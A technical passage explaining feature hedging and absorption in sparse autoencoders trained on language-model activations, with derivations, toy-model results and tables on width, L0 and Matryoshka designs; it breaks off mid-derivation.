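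All four predicted signs match the experiments, as does the predicted bias of 0.2 for the independent pair. The predicted sizes are less accurate. For the hierarchy, the formula gives 0.20, while the trained latent had about 0.25. For the positively correlated pair, it gives 0.10, half the value for the hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues, however, describe the mixing in the two cases as nearly the same.

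The fixed activation explains the gap. A real latent can fire more strongly when f2 is also present, which makes a larger share of f2 worthwhile. But whatever its encoder does, an SAE with one latent can output only the bias plus some multiple of one vector, so all its outputs lie on a straight line. Its reconstruction error can't be lower than that of the line that fits the data best, which statisticians call the first principal component. The angle θ between this line and f1 satisfies

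tan 2θ = 2c / (v1 − v2)

Here v1 and v2 are the variances of the two features' firing, P(f1)(1 − P(f1)) and P(f2)(1 − P(f2)), and c is their covariance, p11 − P(f1)P(f2). In the hierarchy, v1 is 0.1875, v2 is 0.0475 and c is 0.0375. These values give an angle of 14 degrees, so the latent contains 0.25 units of f2 for each unit of f1.

| Relation | f2 per unit of f1, fixed activation | f2 per unit of f1, best line | Result of training |
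|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict hierarchy | 0.20 | 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Positive correlation | 0.10 | 0.23 | slightly below the hierarchy (low L1) |
| Anti-correlation | −0.10 | −0.37 | negative |

For the first three relations, a ReLU encoder can compute exactly the activations that the best line requires. For the anti-correlated pair, using the best line would require the latent to fire on inputs that contain neither feature, which make up 60% of the data. Even a modest L1 penalty discourages this, and the lowest loss then occurs near the −0.10 given by the simpler formula.

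The covariance decides the sign, so any departure from independence tilts the latent one way or the other.

### A tied latent and its angle

To find out which term of the loss was responsible, Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss of a tied latent for a hierarchical pair of features. They left out the bias, set the latent to a unit-length mixture of parent and child, and varied the proportions. In every plot, the loss was lowest between the parent and an equal mixture of the two.

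Writing the latent in terms of its angle θ from the parent gives the position of this minimum:

latent = cos θ · parent + sin θ · child

A tied latent without a bias reconstructs each input as its projection onto the latent's direction. If only the parent is present, the squared error is sin²θ. If both are present, it is 1 − sin 2θ. The average over all inputs is

MSE = p10 · sin²θ + p11 · (1 − sin 2θ)

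Setting the slope to zero gives p10 · sin 2θ = 2 · p11 · cos 2θ, or

tan 2θ = 2 · p11 / p10

In their forum post, Chanin and colleagues write the same solution as a quadratic equation for the parent's share of the mixture. The angle is zero only if p11 is zero, meaning the child never fires.

In one of the paper's two examples, the parent fires alone on 30% of inputs and with the child on 10%. Here tan 2θ is 0.67, so θ is about 17 degrees.

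| Angle from the parent | Error, parent alone | Error, both present | MSE | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (parent only) | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 17° (lowest MSE) | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 | 0.412 |
| 45° (equal mixture) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.354 |

Hedging therefore lowers the reconstruction error by 30%, even without a sparsity penalty in the loss. In the other example, the parent fires alone on 10% of inputs and with the child on 30%. The best angle is 40 degrees, close to an equal mixture, and hedging reduces the MSE from 0.300 to 0.046.

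A small tilt always lowers the error because the error is squared. For a small angle θ in radians, tilting adds about θ² to the error when the parent is present alone but removes about 2θ when the parent and child are both present. With the probabilities in the table, a one-degree tilt adds 0.0001 to the MSE and removes 0.0035. A rarer child makes the best angle smaller but not zero.

Omitting the bias changes the result little. For the hierarchy in the one-latent experiment, where p11 is 0.05 and p10 is 0.20, this formula gives 0.24 units of the child per unit of the parent, compared with 0.25 when the bias is free.

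### What the L1 penalty can and cannot remove

The last column of the table shows why the L1 penalty hardly affects this minimum. The child never fires alone, so the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as before. It activates slightly less strongly when the parent fires alone and more strongly when both fire, and its average activation rises only from 0.400 to 0.412. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the tilt adds 0.0012 to the penalty but reduces the MSE by 0.030.

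Near 17 degrees, the average activation is also almost constant, so the penalty barely moves the minimum. A coefficient of 0.1 shifts it about 0.2 degrees towards the child. An L0 penalty would be the same at every angle in the table.

The positively correlated pair differs because f2 also fires without f1, on 7.5% of inputs. If the encoder contains some f2, the latent fires weakly on these inputs, which raises its firing rate from 25% to 32.5%. Each additional activation adds to the L1 penalty, so with a high enough L1 coefficient, the loss is lower when the encoder contains no f2.

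That explains the encoder but only part of the decoder. Even if the latent never fires on a lone f2, the least-squares decoder still includes 0.10 of f2, because f2 is more common when f1 is present. Chanin and colleagues report that the SAE with a coefficient of 0.1 learned the correct features, but they do not explain why this result is cleaner than the reconstruction error predicts.

When the features are anti-correlated, the encoder contains a negative component of f2, which can only reduce the latent's activation. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove this because the component creates no additional activations to suppress.

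### Removing the square

If the square makes small tilts worthwhile, an error without the square should behave differently. The forum post by Chanin and colleagues tests this with the plain distance between an input and its reconstruction. For the tied latent, the average distance is

p10 · sin θ + p11 · (cos θ − sin θ)

for angles up to 45 degrees. Near zero its slope is p10 − p11, so tilting the latent away from the parent raises the error whenever the parent fires alone more often than with the child. The post's example has p10 = 0.35 and p11 = 0.20. The average distance is 0.20 at the true parent and 0.25 at the equal mixture, with higher values in between. The MSE for the same data is lowest at about 24 degrees.

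The plain distance can have two minima, and training might end in the wrong one. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed snap loss, which starts training with MSE, which has a single minimum, and switches to the plain distance once the latents are near the true features. With one latent, snap loss recovered f1 exactly for the hierarchical, correlated and anti-correlated pairs, and set the bias to zero.

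A larger toy model used an SAE with five latents on 20 features with random correlations. Five of the features were uncorrelated with one another and fired about 25% of the time, while the others fired about 10%. Under MSE, the latents mostly represented the five common features but contained parts of all the rest. Snap loss removed most of this mixing. When the less common features fired 15% of the time instead, the mixing under MSE became much stronger, and snap loss no longer removed it.

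Chanin and colleagues had hoped that general features would mostly fire without any particular child. A feature for "noun", for instance, seldom fires with any one noun, but it always fires with some noun, so it may never fire alone. They tested this case with 14 children that each fired with a probability of 2%, and a parent that fired only when at least one of them did. The parent's latent contained some of each child's feature, even with snap loss.

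In SAEs trained on a language model, snap loss made no clear difference to reconstruction or to the SAEBench scores. Chanin and colleagues thought this was consistent with the SAEs hedging either too much for snap loss to remove or too little to notice. They left snap loss out of the May paper.

### Hedging compared with absorption

The paper sets the two faults side by side:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
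|---|---|---|
| Result | a latent with arbitrary exceptions | a latent that contains parts of correlated features |
| Cause | sparsity penalty | reconstruction error |
| Latents | both features have one | one feature has none |
| Encoder and decoder | change in different ways | change in the same way |
| Gets worse as the SAE becomes | wider | narrower |
| Relation between the features | hierarchy | any correlation |

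The hedging entries fit the algebra above, except when features are positively correlated and the penalty is strong. The absorption entries on cause and hierarchy are too narrow, because a BatchTopK SAE absorbed a parent feature without a sparsity penalty, and an SAE with spare latents merged two independent features.

The row on width matters most in practice. Wider SAEs absorb more, which might suggest using narrower ones, but a narrower SAE leaves more features without a latent and so hedges more. (Chanin and colleagues later in the same paper try to balance the two faults in nested dictionaries.)

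Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm in SAEs trained on language models, because the SAEs are almost certainly too narrow and nearly every feature should correlate with some others. Hedging would look like noise in each latent and make latents worse at detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. They suspect this partly explains why SAEs do worse on these tasks than simple methods such as linear probes, but they do not test this directly.

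### Measuring hedging in a language model

Chanin and colleagues could not measure the mixing directly because they had no list of a language model's true features. So they added latents to a trained SAE and looked at how the original latents changed. If an original latent contains part of a missing feature, that part should disappear once the feature has its own latent.

Their measure, the *hedging degree*, works as follows:

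1. Train an SAE on 250 million tokens of text and make two copies.
2. Add N new latents with random directions to one copy. The paper uses N = 64.
3. Train both copies on the same further 250 million tokens.
4. For each original latent, subtract its decoder vector in the unextended copy from its decoder vector in the extended copy, with both vectors at length 1. Call the difference δ.
5. Project δ onto the space that the 64 new decoder vectors span, and measure the length of the result.
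6. Do the same with 64 random vectors, subtract this second length from the first, and average over all original latents.

As a formula, where i runs over the original latents,

h = average over i of (‖projection of δᵢ onto the new latents‖ − ‖projection of δᵢ onto random latents‖)

The copy without new latents controls for changes that would have happened anyway with more training. The random vectors control for accidental overlap, since any change has some projection onto any 64 directions. A value above zero means the old latents changed along the directions of the new ones by more than this accidental amount.

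Suppose the single latent from the hierarchy contains 0.25 of the child for each unit of the parent, and a new latent then takes over the child completely. The old latent loses its child component, which had a length of 0.24. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions capture about a sixth of the length of any vector, or 0.04 here. After subtracting that, this latent would contribute about 0.20 to the average.

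The measure uses the decoder because absorption changes only the encoder vector of the parent's latent. Chanin and colleagues conclude that a change in the old decoder vectors can't be due to absorption.

Absorption can still make the hedging degree too low. If the new latent absorbs the parent, its decoder vector is parent + child and no longer lines up with what the old latent lost. In the example, this reduces the projection from 0.24 to 0.15.

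The hedging degree also depends on N. For a BatchTopK SAE with 8,192 latents, it rose until N reached about 250. Chanin and colleagues chose 64 because it is small compared with 2,304 dimensions but large enough that a single odd latent should not dominate. The hedging degree therefore measures mixing with only the missing features that the next 64 latents learn, and the total number of missing features is unknown.

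### The results across widths

Chanin and colleagues trained L1 and BatchTopK SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B, mostly on layer 12, and on Llama-3.2-1B as a check. The hedging degree fell steeply as width increased but never reached zero. It was especially high in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer.

L0 affected hedging much less than width did. Across L0 values from about 5 to 200, only BatchTopK SAEs with a very low L0 seemed to hedge more. The layer made no large difference.

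The theory predicts this fall with width, but part of it may come from averaging over every old latent when there are always 64 new ones. Suppose each new latent removes a component of length 0.25 from exactly one old latent. Ignoring the random baseline, the average change is then 0.125 in an SAE with 128 latents and 0.0002 in one with 65,536. The curve would fall even if the wider SAE had as much mixing per latent. Comparing widths fairly would require adding latents in proportion to the width or averaging only over the old latents most related to the new ones.

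An experiment in the forum post largely avoids this problem because it measures the share of each change that lies along the new latents. Chanin and colleagues started with an SAE of 64 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and added 64 more at a time until it had 512. They trained the SAE at each width on the same 600 million tokens in total. About 40 to 50% of the change in the old decoder vectors lay in the space of the new latents, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions. The share also fell as the SAE grew. This supports the predicted effect of width, though only up to 512 latents, far fewer than in the SAEs researchers normally use.

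BatchTopK SAEs had a higher hedging degree than L1 SAEs. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty removes some hedging between positively correlated features, as it did in the toy model. But they trained the BatchTopK SAEs with a learning rate about four times that of the L1 SAEs. The hedging degree measures the length of a change, so latents that move further in general can also score higher.

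### Other reasons for a latent to move

The random baseline is easy to beat. Activations in a language model vary much more in some directions than in others, and trained latents, old or new, tend to point in the directions that vary most. Changes in the old latents should therefore overlap more with trained latents than with random vectors, even without hedging. Projecting the changes onto 64 trained latents from an unrelated SAE would be a stricter test, but neither the post nor the paper reports one.

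The hedging degree also ignores the direction of movement. Under hedging, an old latent should lose a positive component of a positively correlated feature and a negative component of an anti-correlated one. But the measure uses only the length of the projection, so a latent that moves towards a new latent for some other reason counts the same as one that moves away.

Ordinary feature splitting could cause such changes too. Suppose an old latent responds to a cluster of similar directions and points at their average. If a new latent takes over one of these directions, the old latent moves away from it, toward the average of the rest. Whether this counts as hedging depends on whether the cluster has a separate parent direction, which the decoder changes alone cannot show. Nabeshima had raised the same question about the toy model.

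In BatchTopK SAEs, the 64 new latents compete with the old ones for the same average of 25 active latents per input, so the old ones fire on different inputs after the extension. Some of the old latents' movement could come from this competition, since a toy SAE in *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* mixed correlated features when its limit on active latents was too low, even though it had a latent for every feature. Competition can't explain all of the hedging, because the L1 SAEs have no such limit and still had a hedging degree above zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found an effect of width alone in toy models, where an SAE with 25 latents for 50 correlated features mixed them even at the best L0.

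### Latents for CSS and "rel"

In a case study, Chanin and colleagues looked at the direction of the change for a single new latent. They trained an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, added one latent, and then trained both the original and the extended SAE on another 250 million tokens.

The new latent fired on references to CSS files in HTML, the code behind web pages. CSS files set a page's visual styles. Among the old latents, number 3094 lost the most of the new latent's direction. It responds to the HTML attribute "rel", which states how a linked file relates to the page. The attribute is mainly used to link CSS files, but it has other uses, such as linking a page's icon.

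This fits a hierarchy with "rel" as the parent and links to CSS as the child. The old "rel" latent would have contained some of the CSS feature because CSS links are so common among its inputs, and it lost that part when the feature got its own latent. Hedging predicts a change in this direction, and the L1 SAE has no fixed limit that could explain it. The random baseline is also less of a concern here, since an unrelated latent would be unlikely to rank first among 8,192.

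But this is one pair, and Chanin and colleagues identified the hierarchy by reading sample texts. They did not measure how often the two concepts occur in the same activation, which the formulas for hedging depend on. Researchers could estimate P(f2 | f1) and P(f2 | not f1) for many such pairs and check whether latents lose the predicted amounts.

### Looking for hedging without retraining

Measuring an SAE's hedging degree requires training it further, which takes a lot of compute. A test that works on a finished SAE would be more practical, and Chanin and colleagues first tried using the length of the bias. In the toy models, the bias contains the average of features that have no latent, so it should shrink as the SAE gets wider. In their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, it shrank until the width reached about 2,000 to 4,000 latents, then grew again up to 131,000. Chanin and colleagues could not explain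 why sparser SAEs in Gemma Scope had much smaller biases.

*HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption that uses 50 families of related words, instead scores hedging as 1 minus the absolute cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors. For Pythia-160m, a small language model, the median score was only 0.014, and the paper concludes that hedging did not cause an unexpected correlation in its data. But a hedging latent with a quarter of the child feature in both vectors would score 0, so a low score does not rule out hedging, and the score is better suited to detecting absorption.

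Even a reliable measure of mixing would not show that the SAE caused it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a setting in which the network under study itself merges correlated features. An SAE latent for the merged direction then does not match the list of features that generated the data, but it describes the network correctly. This could not happen in the toy experiments on hedging, because the experimenters added up the true feature directions themselves.

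## Too few active latents as a second cause of hedging, August 2025

An SAE can have a latent for every feature and still be unable to activate enough of them at once. In August 2025, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued in *Sparse but Wrong* that this limit also corrupts the dictionary. They claimed that each data set has a correct L0, and that an SAE trained at any other value learns wrong features. They describe the errors caused by too low an L0 as a form of hedging, like the mixing of features in SAEs that are too narrow.

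### One active latent for two features

The smallest case has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and a tied SAE without a bias. The SAE has two latents, but only one may fire on each input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso analyse a version of this in an appendix. A symmetric version, which they don't work through, is easier to calculate. Let each latent tilt towards the other feature by the same angle θ:

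latent 1 = cos θ · f1 + sin θ · f2

latent 2 = cos θ · f2 + sin θ · f1

If only one feature is present, its latent fires and leaves a squared error of sin²θ. If both are present, the latents tie, and whichever fires leaves an error of 1 − sin 2θ. With s as the probability that exactly one feature fires,

MSE = s · sin²θ + p11 · (1 − sin 2θ)

which is lowest at

tan 2θ = 2 · p11 / s

This is the formula for the single latent of a narrow SAE, with s in place of p10. The formulas match because, on inputs with both features, a latent that isn't allowed to fire has the same effect as a missing one. For s = 0.3 and p11 = 0.1, the best angle is 17 degrees, and the error falls from 0.100 to 0.070.

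Symmetric mixing gives a lower error than the true features, but tilting only one latent can lower it further. Suppose each feature fires alone on 15% of inputs. If latent 2 stays at f2 and latent 1 tilts 27 degrees toward it, the error drops to 0.050. Latent 2 then reproduces a lone f2 exactly, and the SAE uses latent 1 for every input where both features fire. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this one-sided mixture in their proof.

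### The same limit with a strict hierarchy

Now let f1 be a parent and f2 its child, so that f2 never fires without f1. If one latent points along f1 and the other along f1 + f2, a single active latent can reconstruct any input exactly. This solution is absorption, as in the BatchTopK toy model with 12 features.

Tied weights don't prevent it here, because two latents that never fire together can't interfere with each other.

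The numerical example in the paper's proof is a strict hierarchy. The parent fires alone on 40% of inputs and with the child on another 40%, and the child never fires alone. The proof keeps the child's latent fixed and tilts the parent's, which lowers the error from 0.4 to 0.154 and shows that the true features aren't optimal. But tilting the child's latent to parent + child instead lowers the error to zero, so the best dictionary for this example absorbs.

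If the child sometimes fires alone, a latent for parent + child makes an error on those inputs, and the best direction lies between the child and the sum. In the table, p11 is 0.1 and the parent fires alone on 30% of inputs.

| Child fires alone (p01) | Best tilt of the child's latent | MSE with true features | MSE with the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° (absorption) | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 38° | 0.100 | 0.022 |
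| 0.15 | 27° | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 0.30 | 17° | 0.100 | 0.070 |

The same shortage of active latents therefore leads to absorption if the child never fires alone and to hedging if it sometimes does. The shift from absorption to hedging is gradual, so a child that rarely fires alone gets a latent close to the one it would get under absorption.

### What correlation adds

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend their proof to any number of features. If some inputs contain more features than the SAE has active latents, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error. Suppose latent i is active on some inputs where feature j is present but latent j is inactive. Tilting latent i towards feature j by a small amount ε reduces the error on these inputs by about 2ε, for features of strength 1. On all other inputs, the tilt increases the error by at most an amount proportional to ε².

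This proof requires only that the two features sometimes occur together. With two latents, even independent features that each fire on a quarter of inputs would produce a one-sided tilt of 17 degrees.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with an L0 of 1.8 on a toy model with five features, about two of them active at a time. They varied the correlation between the first feature and the other four from −0.5 to 0.5. With no correlation, the latents did not mix features. With positive correlation, the latents for the other four features contained some of the first feature, and with negative correlation they contained a negative amount of it. Lowering L0 from 2.0 to 1.7 increased the mixing, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

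The difference probably arises because the proof leaves out the bias. With a bias, as in the single-latent SAE, the best amount of the omitted feature is zero for independent features and negative for anti-correlated ones. In the proof, the amount can't be negative, because all strengths are positive and the slope always points towards adding the missing feature. The paper remarks that correlation sets the sign of the mixing, but this is true only when the SAE has a bias.

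This reasoning fits BatchTopK, which uses one cutoff for the whole batch, so a feature's chance of losing its slot hardly depends on which other features are present. In a plain TopK SAE, features compete within each input, so even independent features might mix slightly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately.

### Fifty features, eleven active

The main toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, and the BatchTopK SAEs trained on it have 50 latents. The most common feature fires on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The features have random positive and negative correlations with each other, and their strengths vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0, the average number of features that fire on an input, as 11.

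| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes correlated features, most severely those for common features |
| 11 | the true features |
| 18 | many correct latents, others with arbitrary mixtures |

They tested whether the loss was responsible for the result at 5 by limiting the correct SAE to five active latents as well. Its MSE was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE with mixed latents. The 4.88 fits an average of 11 active features per input, although the stated firing rates add up to only 9.9. With 11 active, the correct SAE keeps the five strongest and omits six, whose average squared strength is about 0.8, giving a total error of about 4.8. Mixing the latents lowers this error by 44%, so a better optimiser would not recover the true features.

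*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* shows the damage as the SAE's L0 falls in smaller steps, with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. Features 1 to 19 are each twice as likely to fire when feature 0 is present. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed feature 0 into all the other latents. At an L0 of 3, it mixed more of feature 0 into each, and the latents for the ten or so most common features no longer matched those features.

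When L0 is above its true value, the errors have a different cause. Many dictionaries can then reconstruct the input perfectly, and the loss does not favor the true one. At an L0 of 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but feature 0 did not leak systematically into the other latents. Rare features were affected most, whereas common features were affected most when L0 was too low. The slope in the proof is consistent with the low-L0 result, because a latent that fires often is active on more of the inputs where another feature is left without an active latent.

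Training also corrects an L0 that starts too high more easily than one that starts too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso moved L0 to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 training steps and trained for another 5,000. An SAE that started at an L0 of 20 ended with the true features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents, perhaps because the mixed dictionary is a local minimum.

The post on the 20-feature model also describes a remedy that doesn't require knowing the true L0 exactly. It sums two reconstruction losses, one computed with four active latents and one with eight. Some hedging remained when the two losses had equal weight, but the SAE recovered all the features when the eight-latent loss had 20 times the weight. The remedy still requires one number below the true L0, one above it, and the right weight.

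### Sparsity–reconstruction curves

Researchers usually compare new SAE designs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0, and they prefer the design with the better curve. *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a companion post to the August paper, rejects two assumptions behind this practice. The first is that at a given L0, the SAE with lower reconstruction error is better. The second is that any reasonably small L0 is valid, and that lowering it therefore changes how many latents fire but not which directions they learn.

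The toy model contradicts both. At L0 values of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much of the variance in the activations as an SAE built by hand from the true features, even though their latents bore almost no relation to those features. A researcher comparing the two curves would have rejected the correct dictionary. The curves are no better as a guide above the true L0, because wrong dictionaries can also reconstruct the data perfectly there.

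Nobody trains the hand-built SAE in practice, so this comparison doesn't show that the curves misrank designs researchers use. *SynthSAEBench*, the artificial benchmark with 16,384 features, tests more directly whether they do. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one after another, had the best reconstruction of five designs but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs matched them best despite poor reconstruction. Strengthening the correlations between features raised explained variance but made the latents slightly worse at detecting their features, as hedging would.

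A low reconstruction error is still somewhat useful because an SAE that omits most of an activation can't explain it. But below the true L0, part of any improvement may come from mixing, and the curve doesn't show how much.

### A test for the wrong L0

In a language model, the number of active features is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE itself. Their first test, from August 2025, works as follows:

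1. Subtract the decoder bias from each activation in a batch and take its inner product with every decoder vector.
2. Sort all these values for the whole batch, from highest to lowest.
3. Read off the value at position n times the batch size, where n is well above any plausible L0.
4. Repeat for SAEs trained at different L0 values and choose the one with the lowest result.

In a clean dictionary, most latents represent features absent from a given input, so their inner products with that input should be close to zero. Latents that contain parts of many features overlap with unrelated inputs. In the 50-feature model, the result was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both tested values of n, and nearly flat just above 11.

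The later conference version of the paper uses a simpler measure, c_dec, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder vectors. If two latents each contain the same extra feature with a component of 0.2, their directions overlap by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B typically overlap by about 0.02, so this mixing would be visible if it affected many latents. Components of 0.1 would give an overlap of 0.01, which is much harder to detect.

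The measure was still lowest near the true L0 when the toy model had 50 features in 40 dimensions. It also worked for an SAE with 25 latents, where the best L0 was 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most common. The correct L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as the data.

The proof behind c_dec assumes that the latents share one extra feature and are otherwise clean. Absorption doesn't fit that assumption, and neither do some forms of hedging. Absorption also makes decoder vectors overlap, so you can't tell from a high c_dec which fault the SAE has. c_dec can also be low when latents are mixed. In *Broken Latents*, the narrow tied SAE had mixed a parent into two children's latents, but small negative components kept those latents perpendicular, so c_dec would count them as clean.

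### An L0 of 200 for Gemma?

For the August paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and varied L0 from 10 to 2,500. The projection test gave its lowest score at an L0 of about 200 to 250.

They then tested the same SAEs with sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks. Performance peaked in the same range, whether the probes used one latent or 16. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. If the right L0 is 200 to 250, most of these SAEs have fewer than half as many active latents as they should.

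The agreement between the two measures is the best evidence for this, because the projection test uses no labels. But this evidence comes from one layer of one model. The later version of the paper adds more layers and JumpReLU SAEs. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec is low over a wide range of L0 values, and it agrees less well with probing at high L0. The paper now recommends c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones.

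The first-letter experiments on Gemma Scope point to a lower L0, roughly 25 to 100. They don't refute the estimate, because those SAEs had a different design and different widths, and spelling is a single task. But they suggest that the best L0 may depend on what someone wants to detect.

JumpReLU SAEs performed better than BatchTopK SAEs at a high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold, while BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all latents, which can let some fire too often and others too rarely.

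If most SAEs do have too low an L0, steering a model with single latents should work less well. A mixed latent might add a combination of concepts that never occurs in text, such as a token that means "dog", "cat" and "fish" together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this as a reason for disappointing steering results but do not test it.

### Later tests

A correct L0 is not enough to recover the features when they overlap heavily. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of two variants of the data. With 20 features active at strength 1, the cross-talk on any one direction is typically about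 0.45. The 50-feature model had no cross-talk, so its exact recovery at an L0 of 11 is a best case.

*SynthSAEBench* also complicates the idea of a single correct L0. Its data have a true L0 of 34, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at values from 15 to 45. As in Gemma Scope, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. The best F1 score for detecting features at any L0 was 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with labels. The SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as the data had features, so hedging from narrow width would remain even at the best L0.

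The effect of too high an L0 may be more common than the experiments with BatchTopK suggest. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with a sparsity penalty on artificial data with nested features. All of them reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about ten times as many active latents as active features. None recovered the full dictionary, and none merged nested features into one latent. The best match between a latent and a feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7.

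These runs covered only ten of the 165 planned settings, so stronger penalties or other widths might give different results. For two nested features, the dictionary with the lowest loss merges them, but training never produced that dictionary in Plascencia's runs. Knowing which dictionary has the lowest loss is therefore not enough to predict what training will find.

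## Setting absorption against hedging in nested dictionaries, 2025

Widening a dictionary makes absorption worse but reduces hedging. A Matryoshka SAE nests narrow dictionaries inside wider ones, so it is a good test of both explanations. Its first few latents form a small SAE, those latents plus some more form a larger one, and so on up to the full width. Nabeshima had tried the design in 2024, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* tested it on Gemma-2-2B in March 2025.

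### The price of a hole

The loss adds up the losses of all the nested SAEs:

loss = Σ_m (‖a − â_m‖² + λS_m) + αL_aux

Here m runs over the chosen sizes, â_m is the activation as reconstructed by the first m latents, and S_m is their sparsity penalty. The innermost latents contribute to every term of the sum, while the last latents contribute only to the final term. The innermost latents therefore have to be useful on many inputs, which favours general features such as "animal".

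Suppose the inner level has one latent, for "animal", and the outer level adds one for "dog". In an ordinary SAE, the "animal" latent can be inactive on dogs without increasing the reconstruction error, because the "dog" latent reconstructs both directions. The inner level has no "dog" latent, so if the "animal" latent is inactive on a dog, the inner reconstruction is zero and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires fully, the error is 1.

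With an L1 penalty, full absorption lowers the penalty by 0.59λ at the outer level and λ at the inner level on each such input, but it adds 1 to the inner reconstruction error. It therefore reduces the total loss only if λ is above about 0.63. In an ordinary SAE, any λ above zero was enough.

The nested loss reduces absorption in this example but does not remove the incentive for it. If the "animal" latent fires more weakly on dogs by a small amount δ, the inner loss rises by δ² and the outer penalty falls by about λδ, since the "dog" latent supplies the missing part while adding almost nothing to the loss. The best δ is λ/2, which is 0.01 for λ = 0.02. The nested loss also does not prevent absorption when parent and child are in the same level.

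The results on Gemma-2-2B fit this account. *Learning Multi-Level Features* used Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents in five nested levels, the smallest with 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate for first-letter features was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

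The paper also gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had a separate latent, and the general latent no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its latent for female names had no such exceptions.

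### The inner level is a narrow SAE

The fix depends on the inner level learning a parent feature with no child features mixed in, and *Broken Latents* had already shown that an SAE with a single latent doesn't do this. The inner level in the example above is such an SAE, and its reconstruction error is lower if the "animal" latent contains some of the "dog" feature.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in a 20-feature toy model from the original Matryoshka work, which has three parents with three mutually exclusive children each. They trained a Matryoshka SAE with levels of 3, 12 and 20 latents. The first three latents matched the three parents, but each also contained parts of that parent's children. *Learning Multi-Level Features* had reported only small overlaps in a similar toy model and counted the result as a success, which is fair relative to the ordinary SAE it was compared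 with.

The mixing also affects the child latents. If the parent's latent adds a small amount of all three child features, each child's latent has to subtract the other two, so it would contain small negative components of those features.

### Opposite signs in the parent's encoder

Both faults change the encoder vector of the parent's latent, but in opposite directions, as Chanin and colleagues point out in their paper on hedging:

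| Fault | Parent latent's encoder | Its activation when the child is present | What the child's latent has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | parent minus some child | too weak | child plus some parent |
| Hedging | parent plus some child | too strong | child minus some parent |

They proposed to play one off against the other by giving each level's loss its own weight:

loss = Σ_m β_m (‖a − â_m‖² + λS_m) + αL_aux

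The result, called a balance Matryoshka SAE, is the standard Matryoshka SAE when every weight β_m is 1 and an ordinary SAE when every weight except the outermost is 0.

The toy test used four perpendicular features, a parent and three children, in 50 dimensions. The parent fired on 25% of inputs, and each child fired on 15% of those inputs. The SAE had four latents, and its only inner level contained just latent 1, so there was only one weight β to choose.

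| Weight on the inner loss | Children in the encoder of latent 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | negative | absorption |
| β = 0.25 | almost none | close to the true features |
| inner level detached | positive | hedging |

In the detached version, latent 1 learns only from the inner loss, as if β were infinite. It therefore trains as a single-latent SAE, and the other three latents adjust to what it learns.

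Chanin and colleagues started training from the correct solution in all three cases to keep the latents in the same order and make the plots easy to compare. They present the test as a way to build intuition. It shows which way the loss pulls an SAE that already has the right features, but not whether an SAE with random starting vectors would arrive at the near-perfect dictionary for β = 0.25.

### Where the balance lies

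The paper gives no formula for the balancing weight, but we can derive a rough one for a single child by ignoring its siblings and the bias. Let r be the fraction of the parent's firings in which the child also fires, and let h be the amount of the child in the decoder vector of the parent's latent.

When the parent fires without the child, both levels wrongly write h of the child and make an error of h². When both fire, the outer level can correct the amount with the child's own latent. The inner level can't, and is left with an error of about (1 − h)². For each firing of the parent the weighted total is

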